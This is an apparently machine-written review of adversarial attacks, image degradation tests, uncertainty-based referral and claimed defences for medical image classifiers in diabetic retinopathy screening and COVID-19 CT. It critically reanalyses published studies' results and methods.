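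Keeping training data private does not by itself protect a network. Bortsova and colleagues trained target networks on about 3,900 retinal photographs and attacked them using substitute networks trained on about 39,000 photographs of other patients. When both networks started from ImageNet weights, the target's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 if the two had the same design and to 0.45 if their designs differed. A small hospital that adapts a popular pre-trained network could therefore be vulnerable to an attacker who has never seen its images.

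In the same experiment, the AUC of networks with random starting weights fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, mainly because they had little accuracy to lose. A DR network with an AUC of 0.61 is useless for screening, so the small drop does not show that random starting weights solve the problem.

This is also a problem for Bortsova and colleagues' advice that developers keep the design confidential and consider doing without public data and pre-training, provided that performance doesn't drop significantly. On retinal images it does drop significantly, since starting from random weights lowered AUC by 0.08 with the large training set and by 0.27 with the small one. Developers who skipped pre-training would be accepting certain harm to patients from missed disease to guard against a hypothetical attack.

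Bortsova and colleagues dispute Ma's claim that medical networks are easy to attack, arguing that black-box attackers had to make visible changes to the images before they could do severe damage. But they tested the range of perturbation budgets only on networks with random starting weights. Their later results show that the argument doesn't hold for retinal networks that share ImageNet weights with the attacker's substitute network, where the AUC was 0.00 at a subtle perturbation budget.

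### Cropping and resizing

Researchers rarely prepare every kind of image they compare in the same way. Xu and colleagues attacked networks for skin photographs, chest X-rays and retinal photographs from Messidor. They resized the retinal photographs to 299 by 299 pixels and the X-rays to 224 by 224. They cropped the skin photographs twice, leaving a central square with sides 70% as long as the photograph's shorter side. The skin task had two classes, the retinal task had several, and the X-ray task allowed more than one diagnosis per image. If one of these networks is more vulnerable, it is impossible to tell whether the disease, the crop or the number of classes is responsible.

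None of the studies compared here measured the effect of image size separately, but a simple calculation suggests its direction. In a network that simply adds up $d$ weighted pixel values, with weights of size $w$, an attack can move the score by $\epsilon d w$ and random changes typically move it by $\epsilon\sqrt{d}\,w$. If the network is equally sensitive to random changes at every resolution, $w$ must shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so

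$$\text{largest shift from an attack} \propto \epsilon \sqrt{d}.$$

For square images, $\sqrt{d}$ is proportional to the width, so the same budget would give an attacker about 2.3 times as much influence over an image 512 pixels wide as over one 224 pixels wide. Real networks are not linear, however, and the effect could go the other way. Microaneurysms are blurrier at lower resolution, so a network may depend on weaker evidence that is easier to disturb.

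The measured vulnerability also depends on whether the attacker alters the original file or the shrunken, cropped image that enters the network. Shrinking a photograph averages neighbouring pixels, which can cancel much of a fine pattern, and cropping discards any changes near the edges. Most tests alter the image after these steps, so they probably overstate what an attacker with access only to the original file could do, unless that attacker plans for the resizing.

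### An attack success rate without a clean baseline

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on seven networks at perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Of their four datasets, only RetinaMNIST concerns DR, and none contains COVID-19 CT scans. The other three are PathMNIST (tissue slides), DermaMNIST (skin images) and CheXpert (chest X-rays). Curl and colleagues describe RetinaMNIST as OCT, but its publisher, the MedMNIST project, distributes it as fundus photographs with five DR grades.

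The main finding is that attack success hardly depended on the size of the change to the image. When the limit on that change grew sixteenfold, the average success of black-box attacks on convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet-50) stayed between 75.5 and 79.0%. Across all tests, the correlation between attack success and the structural similarity score (SSIM) was only −0.11.

Curl and colleagues' results conflict with the other evidence. In Ma's X-ray test, accuracy after FGSM fell from 16.3% to 1.9% when the perturbation budget rose from 0.3/255 to 1/255. The results probably differ because Curl and colleagues used ImageNet weights without training the networks on the medical images, then counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success. A network that guesses evenly among five grades of diabetic retinopathy is wrong 80% of the time without any attack. Curl and colleagues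 don't report accuracy on unaltered images, so their success rates may mostly reflect how poorly the networks classified the images before the attack.

They also report a perfect inverse rank correlation between the total size of the change, $\|\delta\|_2$, and PSNR, a common measure of image quality. This follows from the definition,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{d\,M^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2},$$

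where $M$ is the largest possible pixel value. With images of a fixed size, a larger change always means a lower PSNR, so the two numbers don't provide separate evidence. The advice to report image quality and budget beside the success rate is still sound, but clean accuracy is the more urgent addition.

### Fragile patterns that predict the diagnosis

A network may be fragile because it has learned patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in five MedMNIST collections of tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal OCT scans, breast ultrasound and CT slices labelled by organ. None of these collections has DR grades or COVID-19 CT scans.

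The researchers first trained a network normally. For each training image it classified correctly, they picked a class at random, altered the image by up to 4/255 so that the network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. To a person, the resulting images would look ordinary but randomly labeled. A new network trained only on these images should fail on unaltered ones unless the tiny changes carry useful information.

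On unaltered test images with their true labels, the new network classified nine tissue types with a balanced accuracy of 59%, compared with 11% for guessing. For pneumonia on X-rays, its balanced accuracy was 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Mouton and colleagues also used adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack keeps altering during training. This discourages it from using fragile patterns. They compared balanced accuracy on clean images, on images attacked with a budget of 4/255, and on images with added noise, blur, compression and similar faults:

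| Collection and training | Clean | Attacked | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary | 88.6% | 0% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.1% | 57.5% | 45.8% |
| Retinal OCT, ordinary | 82.9% | 0% | 27.7% |
| Retinal OCT, adversarial | 72.6% | 59.0% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points across the five collections. A network with a higher clean score can therefore be more fragile, and ranking networks by clean accuracy may favor those that rely on fragile patterns. Adversarial training also helped with degraded images in every collection except the pneumonia X-rays.

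These results weaken Ma's explanation that oversized networks are the main cause of the vulnerability. Mouton and colleagues used a 16-layer network without pre-training, and its accuracy also collapsed under attack. If fragile patterns predict the label, training can lead a smaller network to learn them too. The results may also help explain why attacks transfer, since two networks trained on the same collection can learn the same patterns. But the images were only 32 pixels wide and the perturbation limit was at least four times Ma's 1/255, so the experiment can't show how much network size matters for DR.

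### Leaked test images

None of these studies measured how leakage changes robust accuracy. Leakage raises clean accuracy, so if an attack reduces every network's accuracy to zero, the network with leaked test images will fall further. At small attack budgets, leakage could raise or lower robust accuracy. A network trained on near-copies of a test slice may classify that slice with a wider safety margin, or it may recognise the patient from faint details that an attack easily destroys.

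Researchers could test how patient leakage changes the measured vulnerability by using a CT collection that identifies patients. They would keep the test slices fixed and train one network only on slices from other patients. They would train a second network on the same number of slices, including some from the test patients. Attacking both networks over a range of budgets would show the effect of leakage separately from that of the amount of data.

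### Choices that move the result

The table shows how each choice affects the result when everything else stays the same.

| Choice | Direction of the effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More classes, untargeted attack | Network looks more vulnerable | Measured on chest X-rays, inferred for DR grades |
| More classes, targeted attack | Network looks less vulnerable | Inferred |
| Higher resolution | Probably more vulnerable at the same budget | Inferred |
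| Attack on the original file, before cropping and resizing | Attack looks weaker | Inferred |
| ImageNet weights in both the real network and the substitute | Black-box attack looks stronger | Measured on retina and chest X-rays, but reversed on lymph nodes with large training sets |
| Substitute trained on other patients | Black-box attack looks weaker | Measured on all three of Bortsova's collections for networks of the same design |
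| Substitute with a different design | Black-box attack looks weaker | Measured on all three of Bortsova's collections |
| Larger budget | Network looks more vulnerable, until accuracy levels off | Measured on retina, chest X-rays and other images |
| Leaked test images | Larger fall from clean accuracy, unknown effect on robust accuracy | Fall inferred, robust accuracy not measured |
| Higher clean accuracy | More room to fall, and sometimes lower robust accuracy | First part is arithmetic, second measured on five collections without DR grades or COVID-19 scans |

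These effects interact, so adding them up won't correct a published result. On lymph-node images, for example, shared pre-training weakened black-box attacks when the target network had a large training set and slightly strengthened them when it had a small one. None of the studies compared here measured any of these effects on COVID-19 CT scans, so a CT study that changes several factors at once can't show which one made its network look fragile.

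## Testing image degradation and the model's own uncertainty

Most bad images in a clinic come from accidents, such as a dirty lens or a patient who coughed, rather than from an attacker looking for the most harmful change. To test how such accidents affect a network, researchers add realistic faults to clean images and count the extra errors. They can also check whether the network's confidence is lowest on the images it gets wrong. If it is, a clinic can send low-confidence images to a doctor.

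### Blur, bad exposure and dirt in retinal photographs

Poor focus, a cataract or a moving eye can blur a fundus photograph, and blur does far more damage to small lesions than to large ones. Suppose a lesion is a round spot whose contrast follows a bell curve of width $s$ pixels, and the blur averages neighbouring pixels with a bell curve of width $\sigma$. The centre of the spot then keeps this share of its contrast:

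$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 2$, a microaneurysm with $s = 1$ keeps 20% of its contrast, while a large haemorrhage with $s = 5$ keeps 86%. The same blur can therefore erase the signs of mild DR while leaving those of moderate DR easy to see. Because the original grade may no longer fit the blurred photograph, graders should reread a sample of the blurred photographs, and "unreadable" should count as a correct answer for any photograph they would reject.

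Researchers can imitate bad exposure by multiplying an image's brightness by $2^e$, so that $e = -1$ halves it and $e = 1$ doubles it. The multiplier should vary smoothly across the image, because real fundus photographs are often unevenly lit. This happens because light has to enter and leave through the pupil and also reflects around the inside of the curved eye.

Dirt on a camera lens leaves the same specks on every photograph, so a realistic test adds identical specks to all the images from one simulated camera and counts how many healthy eyes the model wrongly flags as diseased.

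Researchers should add these faults to the full-size photograph, before software prepares it for the network. A two-pixel blur in an image 3,000 pixels wide becomes a third of a pixel when software shrinks the image to 500. Preparation can also remove a fault. For many DR networks, software subtracts the local average colour from each photograph, which removes gradual changes in brightness. Uneven lighting added after that step would test a fault that rarely reaches the network.

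### Noise, reconstruction, motion and compression in CT

The standard deviation of CT noise is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\text{dose}}$, so halving the X-ray dose raises the noise by about 41%. The scanner's computer combines measurements from many angles, which turns noise into grain and streaks. Adding independent noise to each pixel of a finished PNG therefore imitates CT noise poorly. Adding noise to the scanner's raw measurements and reconstructing the image again works better.

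Raw measurements also let researchers vary the reconstruction settings. A sharper setting brings out both vessel edges and noise, and thicker slices smooth both. If a patch of ground-glass is 1 mm thick and 200 Hounsfield units brighter than the lung around it, a 5 mm slice shows it as only 40 units brighter. The public COVID-19 collections don't include raw measurements, but researchers can imitate thicker slices by averaging thin, adjoining ones. This doesn't work with MosMedData because there are gaps between its slices.

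Breathing during a scan blurs or doubles the edges of vessels. Lungs also look denser if the scan is taken after the patient has breathed out, which can resemble ground-glass opacity. Very sick patients find it harder to hold their breath, so motion may be more common in COVID-19 scans, and a model may use it as a shortcut to identify the disease. A test should therefore add the same motion to both classes. It should also apply the same JPEG compression to both, since compression discards fine detail and can leave visible edges between blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Researchers can save each slice at several quality settings, but they need to start from uncompressed images to know how much damage they have added.

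### Matching the strength of a fault to a clinic

ImageNet-C, a well-known set of corruptions for everyday photographs, has 15 types, each at five strengths. Some, such as snow, have no medical equivalent, and the strengths can also be wrong for medical images. The mildest random noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.08 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 20 grey levels. In a CT window from −1,150 to 350 Hounsfield units, that is 120 units, far more than in many routine scans. An amount of blur that leaves a dog easy to recognise can erase every microaneurysm in a retinal photograph.

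Researchers can instead measure sharpness and brightness in a few hundred consecutive photographs from a clinic, including the rejected ones. They can then set one degradation strength to match a typical photograph, another to match the worst tenth, and a third to match the quality at which staff retake the picture.

The results also need weighting by how often each fault occurs. In Lee's study of American veterans, 16% of visits in Seattle produced unreadable photographs, compared with 2.5% in Atlanta. If a network were right about 90% of readable cases and 60% of unreadable ones, its accuracy would be 85% in Seattle and 89% in Atlanta, and an equal average over five strengths of degradation would not reflect either clinic's mix of images.

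### Average failure and worst-case failure

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measure how often a network stays correct when an image changes at random. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, they define probabilistic robustness as

$$R(x,\gamma) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f_\theta(x+\delta) = y\big], \qquad \|\delta\| \le \gamma,$$

where the researcher chooses how to draw the random change $\delta$, and $\gamma$ limits its size. A worst-case test asks only whether any harmful change exists within the limit.

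A network can have high probabilistic robustness and still be vulnerable to attack. In the earlier example of a network that adds up weighted pixel values, an attack of two grey levels reversed the diagnosis, but random changes of that size typically move the score only about a two-hundredth of the distance needed to reverse it. The network's probabilistic robustness is therefore practically 100%, although an attack always succeeds.

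Average robustness also doesn't show which patients are at risk. A robustness of 90% could mean that every patient's image fails one time in ten, or that a tenth of patients' images fail every time. Retaking the photograph would help in the first case but not in the second. Detecting rare failures also requires many random draws. If 100 draws for one image produce no error, its true failure rate could still be almost 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

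Zhang and colleagues tested two networks on PathMNIST tissue slides, not on diabetic retinopathy images or CT scans. ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of clean images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness was 66.0% with defocus and 40.2% with motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more robust to defocus, at 72.3%, but about the same with motion blur, at 40.7%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that average results are more relevant to practice than worst-case results. That is true for estimating how many errors accidents will cause, if the simulated accidents are realistic. But they adapted their corruptions from general computer vision, so 40.2% is not an estimate of accuracy in a laboratory with a shaky microscope. They also report no attacks on the two networks, so the experiment doesn't show how closely average and worst-case results agree.

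### Bad lighting chosen by an attacker

In *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery*, Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) searched for the most harmful change to an image, but tried to limit it to changes a camera might produce. They made brighter and darker copies of each EyePACS photograph and blended them smoothly, adjusting the blend region by region to raise the network's loss.

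These photographs looked natural and fooled the attacked network 98.1 to 99.7% of the time. When Cheng and colleagues tested them on two other networks, the success rate was only 7.8 to 10.9%. Without the smoothing step, 45.2 to 80.9% of attacks fooled the other networks, but the photographs contained visible noise. The harmful lighting patterns therefore seem to be specific to each network, which suggests that an ordinary badly lit photograph would seldom contain one by chance.

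A second version of the attack also mixed each pixel with its neighbours. It carried over in 24.9 to 84.6% of cases but altered the photographs much more. The results tended to look overexposed, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that DR grading is sensitive to exposure and low contrast. But mixing pixels can also blur or sharpen parts of the image, so exposure may not be the cause. They also didn't test random changes in exposure. A clinic therefore can't use these success rates to predict how many of its own dark or overexposed photographs a network would misread.

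### Passing the least certain cases to a doctor

No network will cope with every bad image, so a clinic might let it decide only the cases where it is most confident. In selective referral, software ranks the cases by uncertainty and sends the most uncertain share to a doctor. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probability of disease, $p$:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

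It is highest, at 1, when $p$ is 50%, and falls to 0.08 when $p$ is 99%.

An ordinary network produces one value of $p$, which can be extreme even for an unfamiliar image. Bayesian methods average the predictions of many versions of the network. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout creates these versions by switching off a random set of the network's units each time it processes the image. Suppose the average is 50% for each of two photographs. If every version gives 50% for the first, the image itself is ambiguous, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. If half the versions give 0% and half give 100% for the second, the training data don't determine the answer, which is called epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the average includes both kinds.

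Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, report accuracy at several referral rates for networks trained on American EyePACS photographs to detect moderate or worse DR. This is what their results for MC dropout would mean for 1,000 patients with one photograph each:

| Sent to a doctor | Decided by the network | Wrong decisions, EyePACS | Wrong decisions, APTOS | APTOS, if referral were random |
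|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 91 (90.9% accuracy) | 132 (86.8%) | 132 |
| 500 | 500 | 13 (97.4%) | 60 (88.1%) | 66 |
| 700 | 300 | 6 (98.1%) | 35 (88.2%) | 40 |

On familiar photographs, referring the half of patients with the most uncertain predictions removes 78 of the network's 91 errors, while random referral would remove about 46. On the Indian APTOS photographs, referral by uncertainty removes 72 errors and random referral 66, so the uncertainty scores barely help there.

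Whether patients benefit also depends on the doctor. The network is wrong about 78 of the 500 referred EyePACS patients, an accuracy of 84%. A doctor with 90% accuracy on these patients would cut total errors from 91 to 63, but one with 80% accuracy would raise them to 113. Referred cases are harder than average, so a doctor's usual accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on these patients.

A clinic can't wait until the end of the year to rank its patients by uncertainty, so it would have to set a threshold in advance. With MC dropout, a randomly chosen photograph from the unfamiliar Indian dataset, APTOS, had a higher uncertainty than one from the American dataset, EyePACS, only 38% of the time. A threshold that referred half the American patients would therefore probably refer less than half the Indian patients, even though the network makes more mistakes on their photographs.

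### How DR became a benchmark for uncertainty

DR suits this research because several countries have free labelled collections and screening programmes already refer patients to specialists. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, set the pattern for later studies. They trained on Kaggle/EyePACS photographs and tested MC dropout on other Kaggle photographs and on the French Messidor collection.

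Referring the 20% of Kaggle photographs with the highest MC dropout uncertainty gave an accuracy of at least 90% at detecting any DR on the rest, compared with about 87% after random referral. For moderate or worse DR, referring 30% raised the AUC from 0.927 to 0.956 on Kaggle and from 0.955 to 0.978 on Messidor. Uncertainty from an ordinary network's single output did worse, and for detecting any DR it was worse than random referral at rates up to about 30%. A Gaussian process, another statistical method for estimating uncertainty, also did worse than MC dropout.

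The referrals often made medical sense. At one threshold, nearly 20% of the referred photographs came from patients with disease in only one eye, compared with about 8% of the retained ones. But MC dropout was less useful for detecting images that weren't of retinas. Leibig and colleagues gave the networks everyday photographs from ImageNet, and the uncertainty scores for these overlapped with the scores for Kaggle's retinal images. Another program, which looked for unusual image features, distinguished the two groups more clearly.

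They also cite an estimate that about 10% of Kaggle photographs are ungradable, but they don't know how many of these had high uncertainty. Researchers could blur the same photographs in steps to test whether poor image quality raises uncertainty. Uncertainty should rise before the network starts missing disease. If it doesn't, a clinic needs a separate check of image quality.

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) turned the referral test into a public benchmark. Until then, researchers had mostly compared uncertainty methods on small datasets with 4 to 16 numbers per case. Filos and colleagues trained networks on Kaggle images and tested them on both Kaggle and APTOS images, which come from different countries. Band and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier benchmark, repeated this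 change of country with a much larger network. They also tested a change of severity by training networks only on grades 0 to 2 and testing them on grades 3 and 4.

Besides MC dropout, both studies tested deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, and mean-field variational inference, which replaces each weight with a bell curve and draws new weights for each run. The table shows accuracy after referral of the most uncertain half:

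| Method | Filos: Kaggle | Filos: APTOS | Band: EyePACS | Band: APTOS | Band: grades 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.1% | 77.5% | 95.9% | 87.6% | 93.2% |
| MC dropout | 91.3% | 84.1% | 97.4% | 88.1% | 99.5% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.1% | 81.1% | 94.5% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 89.9% | 84.3% | 97.2% | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| Ensemble of MC dropout networks | 92.4% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 88.0% | 99.4% |

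### Whether the rankings held

In the earlier benchmark, the ranking of methods hardly changed between countries. An ensemble of MC dropout networks did best on both collections, and MC dropout and deep ensembles were almost tied on APTOS. In the later benchmark, the ensemble of MC dropout networks did worse on APTOS than both a deep ensemble and mean-field variational inference. An ensemble of mean-field networks did best there, with 93.7%.

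The two studies differed in too many ways to say why their results differed. Filos and colleagues used a small network with about 2.5 million weights and random starting values, and gave the mean-field version fewer channels to keep its size equal. Band and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and prepared the photographs differently. In their tests, a change in preparation alone raised a deep ensemble's AUC on APTOS at 70% referral from 0.67 to 0.82. The change was to how widely the software averaged the local colour before subtracting it.

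The usual measures did not reveal the failure on APTOS. Without referral, MC dropout had a higher AUC on APTOS (0.940) than on EyePACS (0.914), and almost every method met the British screening programme's minimum of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. After 70% referral, MC dropout's AUC on APTOS was only 0.653, although its accuracy was still 88%. This can happen when one class is rare among the retained photographs and the network confidently misclassifies many of them. Band and colleagues also resampled APTOS to match the mix of grades in EyePACS, but the problem remained, so the difference in grades doesn't explain it.

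MC dropout still performed best when the severity of disease changed. Before any referral, it detected 86.4% of severe and proliferative cases, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. One variant of mean-field inference detected only 52.0%, and 59.3% after referral of half the cases. Every eye in this test is diseased, so a network that labelled every eye as diseased would score 100%. With a wider colour average, MC dropout detected 93.5% of the severe cases, but its accuracy on grades 0 to 2 fell from 90.5% to 76.1%, so the apparent gain may only mean that it labelled more eyes as diseased.

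In 2022, Dustin Tran and colleagues extended Band's code to vision transformers, a newer family of networks. Akram, Adnan and colleagues (2025) continued the Bayesian work in *Uncertainty-aware diabetic retinopathy detection using deep learning enhanced by Bayesian approaches*. In *Graph-enhanced deep learning for diabetic retinopathy diagnosis*, Akter, Ahad and colleagues (2025) trained a network to score the quality of each photograph as well as estimate its own uncertainty. Measuring both addresses a distinction that Leibig and colleagues left unresolved, between images the model is uncertain about and images that can't be graded. To rank the competing methods, researchers would still need to run them with the same network and image preparation on several outside collections.

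### Referral tests for COVID-19 CT

The three referral studies used only retinal photographs, and it is unclear how many comparable tests exist for COVID-19 CT. Researchers could run a small one with existing data by training a network on the MosMedData scans graded CT-0 to CT-2 and testing it on the 47 graded CT-3 or CT-4, much as Band and colleagues did with severe DR. The result would be imprecise. If the network detected 45 of the 47, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 86% to 99%.

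A CT test also has to rank whole scans, because doctors read whole scans rather than single slices. If a clinic referred every scan with at least one uncertain slice, and 1% of slices were uncertain independently of one another, 87% of scans with 200 slices would go to a doctor. The real share would be lower because neighbouring slices resemble each other, but researchers should still combine the slices into one score per patient before they choose a threshold.

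## Judging a claimed defence

Referring uncertain cases to a doctor gives little protection against attacks, because an attacked network is often fully confident in its wrong answer. Researchers have therefore tried training networks on adversarial images, cleaning or averaging the input, and detecting altered images. Papers on all three kinds of defence report large gains, but many tested the defence only against attacks designed for the undefended network.

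A defence can also make a network worse on ordinary images. Suppose it lowers clean accuracy by $c$ percentage points and raises accuracy on attacked images by $r$ points. It improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than this share of all images:

$$q = \frac{c}{c+r}$$

A defence that lowers accuracy on clean images by 5 percentage points and raises it on attacked images by 80 is worthwhile only if attackers alter at least 6% of images. The attacks on clinics that Finlayson and colleagues describe are hypothetical, so even a small loss of accuracy on clean images matters.

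### Training on adversarial images

In adversarial training, the computer attacks the network as it currently stands, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, and repeats this for every batch:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The repeated attacks used in adversarial training make it slow. *MedRDF* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) reports that on chest X-rays, adversarial training took 1.50 hours for a ResNet-18 and 4.17 hours for a ResNet-50, compared with 0.51 and 0.66 hours for ordinary training.

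Xiang and colleagues adapted the method to COVID-19 CT. Their contour-attention defence, CAP, makes a filtered copy of each slice that keeps the outline of the lungs but smooths away fine detail. It uses the original and the copy to calculate small harmful changes to the network's attention weights, which control how the network relates different parts of the image. The network then has to learn despite these changes. They trained and tested it on the Soares dataset and compared it with other forms of adversarial training:

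| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.5% | 79.3% |
| TRADES, which penalises different answers for clean and attacked images | 88.7% | 74.3% |
| FAT, which trains on milder attacks | 92.8% | 80.9% |
| CAP | 93.0% | 85.9% |

The comparison has no undefended network, so it doesn't show how much CAP lowers clean accuracy. Other researchers' undefended networks scored 97.5 to 98.5% on random splits of the same dataset, which suggests a loss of about 5 points. CAP took 113 seconds per pass through the training data, so the full 200 passes would take more than six hours.

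In *Universal Adversarial Framework to Improve Adversarial Robustness for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, Mukherjee, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2023) tried an approach for DR that needs less computation. They trained seven networks to give all five grades. For each network, they calculated one universal pattern that changed more than 90% of its answers, using at most five passes through the data. They then trained each network further on APTOS photographs with that network's pattern added, and combined the seven networks by majority vote.

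The paper reports quadratic-weighted kappa instead of accuracy. Before the extra training, the combined networks scored 0.86 on unaltered photographs and between 0.48 and 0.73 on photographs altered with the seven patterns. After it, they scored between 0.65 and 0.86 on the altered photographs. The abstract describes a maximum gain of 31.92 in kappa. This seems to be a relative gain, since kappa can't exceed 1 and one network's score rose from 0.024 to 0.787.

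Mukherjee and colleagues appear to have tested the defended networks only with the old patterns. An attacker could calculate a new pattern for each defended network in a few more passes. One of the old patterns also still worked. The pattern made for ResNet18 left EfficientNetB0 with a kappa of 0.18, the same as before the extra training. Mukherjee and colleagues don't report the size of the patterns. They also don't report the kappa on unaltered photographs after the extra training, so it is unknown whether the training made the networks worse on those photographs.

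Lal, Rehman and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion*, trained a network to sort retinal photographs into three grades of DR. The network classified every unaltered photograph correctly but misclassified every one attacked with FGSM. After training on a mixture of unaltered, attacked and noisy photographs, it classified 92% of a similar mixture correctly. That figure pools all the photographs, so it doesn't show the network's accuracy on unaltered or attacked photographs separately.

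Their other defence, feature fusion, adds standard measurements of edges and texture to the network's own features and passes the combined set to a simpler classifier. It reached 99.9%, compared with 80.9% for the network's features alone and 82.3% for the measurements alone. Again, Lal and colleagues don't separate clean images from attacked ones. They also expanded 1,000 photographs to 6,497 by flipping and rotating them, and don't say whether they kept all versions of a photograph on the same side of the split. The perfect score before the attack is another warning sign, because ophthalmologists often disagree about mild DR.

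### Cleaning or averaging the input

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, ideally keeping the anatomy and removing the attack. Ashraf and colleagues tested one on children's chest X-rays. The PGD attack had lowered accuracy by up to 67%, and the autoencoder raised it by up to 16%. They also describe FUIT, a defence for COVID-19 networks that read X-rays and CT scans. It groups similar pixel values so that a small change often makes no difference, but transforming every test image takes time.

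Dong and colleagues warned that cleaning an image can also remove small lesions. Xu and colleagues tried a defence designed for everyday photographs, which randomly resizes each image and pads its edges. It lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on unattacked chest X-rays from 92.6% to 53.0%.

Their own defence, MedRDF, makes 10,000 noisy copies of each image, filters them to reduce the noise, and takes a majority vote of the network's answers. The test images are chest X-rays, not CT scans, though Ashraf and colleagues describe them only as "COVID-19". MedRDF lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 94.4% to 91.2% and raised its accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 0% to 89.6%. It took 3.8 seconds per image. Using only 100 copies cut this to 0.1 seconds and lowered accuracy by about a percentage point in most tests.

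The results for a ResNet-50 at different noise levels show a problem with the attack:

| Budget | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.15 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.6% | 77.4% | 50.0% |
| 4/255 | 91.8% | 82.0% | 54.0% |
| 8/255 | 91.2% | 84.8% | 59.6% |
| 16/255 | 91.4% | 89.4% | 73.0% |

At the two higher noise levels, the defended network did better as the attack got larger. A thorough attack can't have this effect. It probably happened because Xu and colleagues calculated the attacks for the network without its noise and filter. An attacker who knew about MedRDF would average the gradient over many noisy copies and look for a change that survived the vote.

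*Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise* (2025) also used COVID-19 chest X-rays. Networks trained on outlines of the X-rays resisted FGSM better than networks trained on the originals, but FGSM is a one-step attack and therefore a weak test.

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, limit how quickly a network's scores can change. If an image moves by a distance $r$, each score moves by at most $2r$. The gap $\Delta$ between the two highest scores can therefore shrink by at most $4r$, and the answer can't change as long as

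$$r < \frac{\Delta}{4}.$$

Here $r$ is $\|\delta\|_2$, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. On ImageNet, the network classified 72.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, and its answers were guaranteed correct for 55.6% at $r = 0.5$. Adding more noise raised the guaranteed share at $r = 2$ from 5.4% to 24.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 69.2%.

These distances are small. In a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.5 spread evenly changes each value by a third of a grey level. A budget of 8/255 per value allows a distance of about 12. The medical gains that Dhar and colleagues highlight are for chest X-rays and skin photographs.

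### Detecting altered images

Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022), in *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*, combined a vote with a detector. A vision transformer processes an image in a series of blocks, and they found that attacks disturbed the later blocks much more than the early ones. They added a small classifier to each of the first five blocks and let these vote with the network's final answer. These are the results for telling DR from no DR in APTOS photographs, with attacks by AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size:

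| Budget | Ordinary network | SEViT |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.6% | 85.6% |
| 0.003 | 0% | 77.4% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 78.3% |
| 0.03 | 0% | 79.0% |

Without an attack, SEViT would make 144 errors in 1,000 photographs, compared with 24 for the ordinary network. By the formula above, SEViT improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than 13% of the photographs. The drop in accuracy was much smaller for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays, where accuracy on unaltered images fell from 96.4% to 94.6%.

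Almalik and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the ordinary network but not the five added classifiers, which cast five of the six votes. The test therefore mainly shows how well these classifiers handle images designed to fool the ordinary network. They left testing against an attacker who knew about all the classifiers to future work. As with MedRDF, accuracy rose slightly with the attack budget. *SEDA* (2023) later added adversarial training to the design, but for chest X-rays.

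SEViT's detector measures how much the six classifiers disagree and flags an image if the disagreement passes a threshold. For attacks that fooled the ordinary network, its average AUC was 0.93 with PGD and three other attacks, but only 0.76 with FGSM on retinal photographs.

Doctors have to read the images a detector flags, though detection doesn't change the diagnosis of the rest. If attackers alter 10 images in 10,000, a detector that catches 90% of attacked images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will catch 9 attacked images and flag about 500 clean ones.

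An attacker may also try to evade the detector. Ma and colleagues reported near-perfect detection, but the attacks they tested were not designed to avoid it. Ashraf and colleagues describe a later attack that disguises the features of altered images. Its developers demonstrated it on X-rays and retinal photographs.

### What a reader should check

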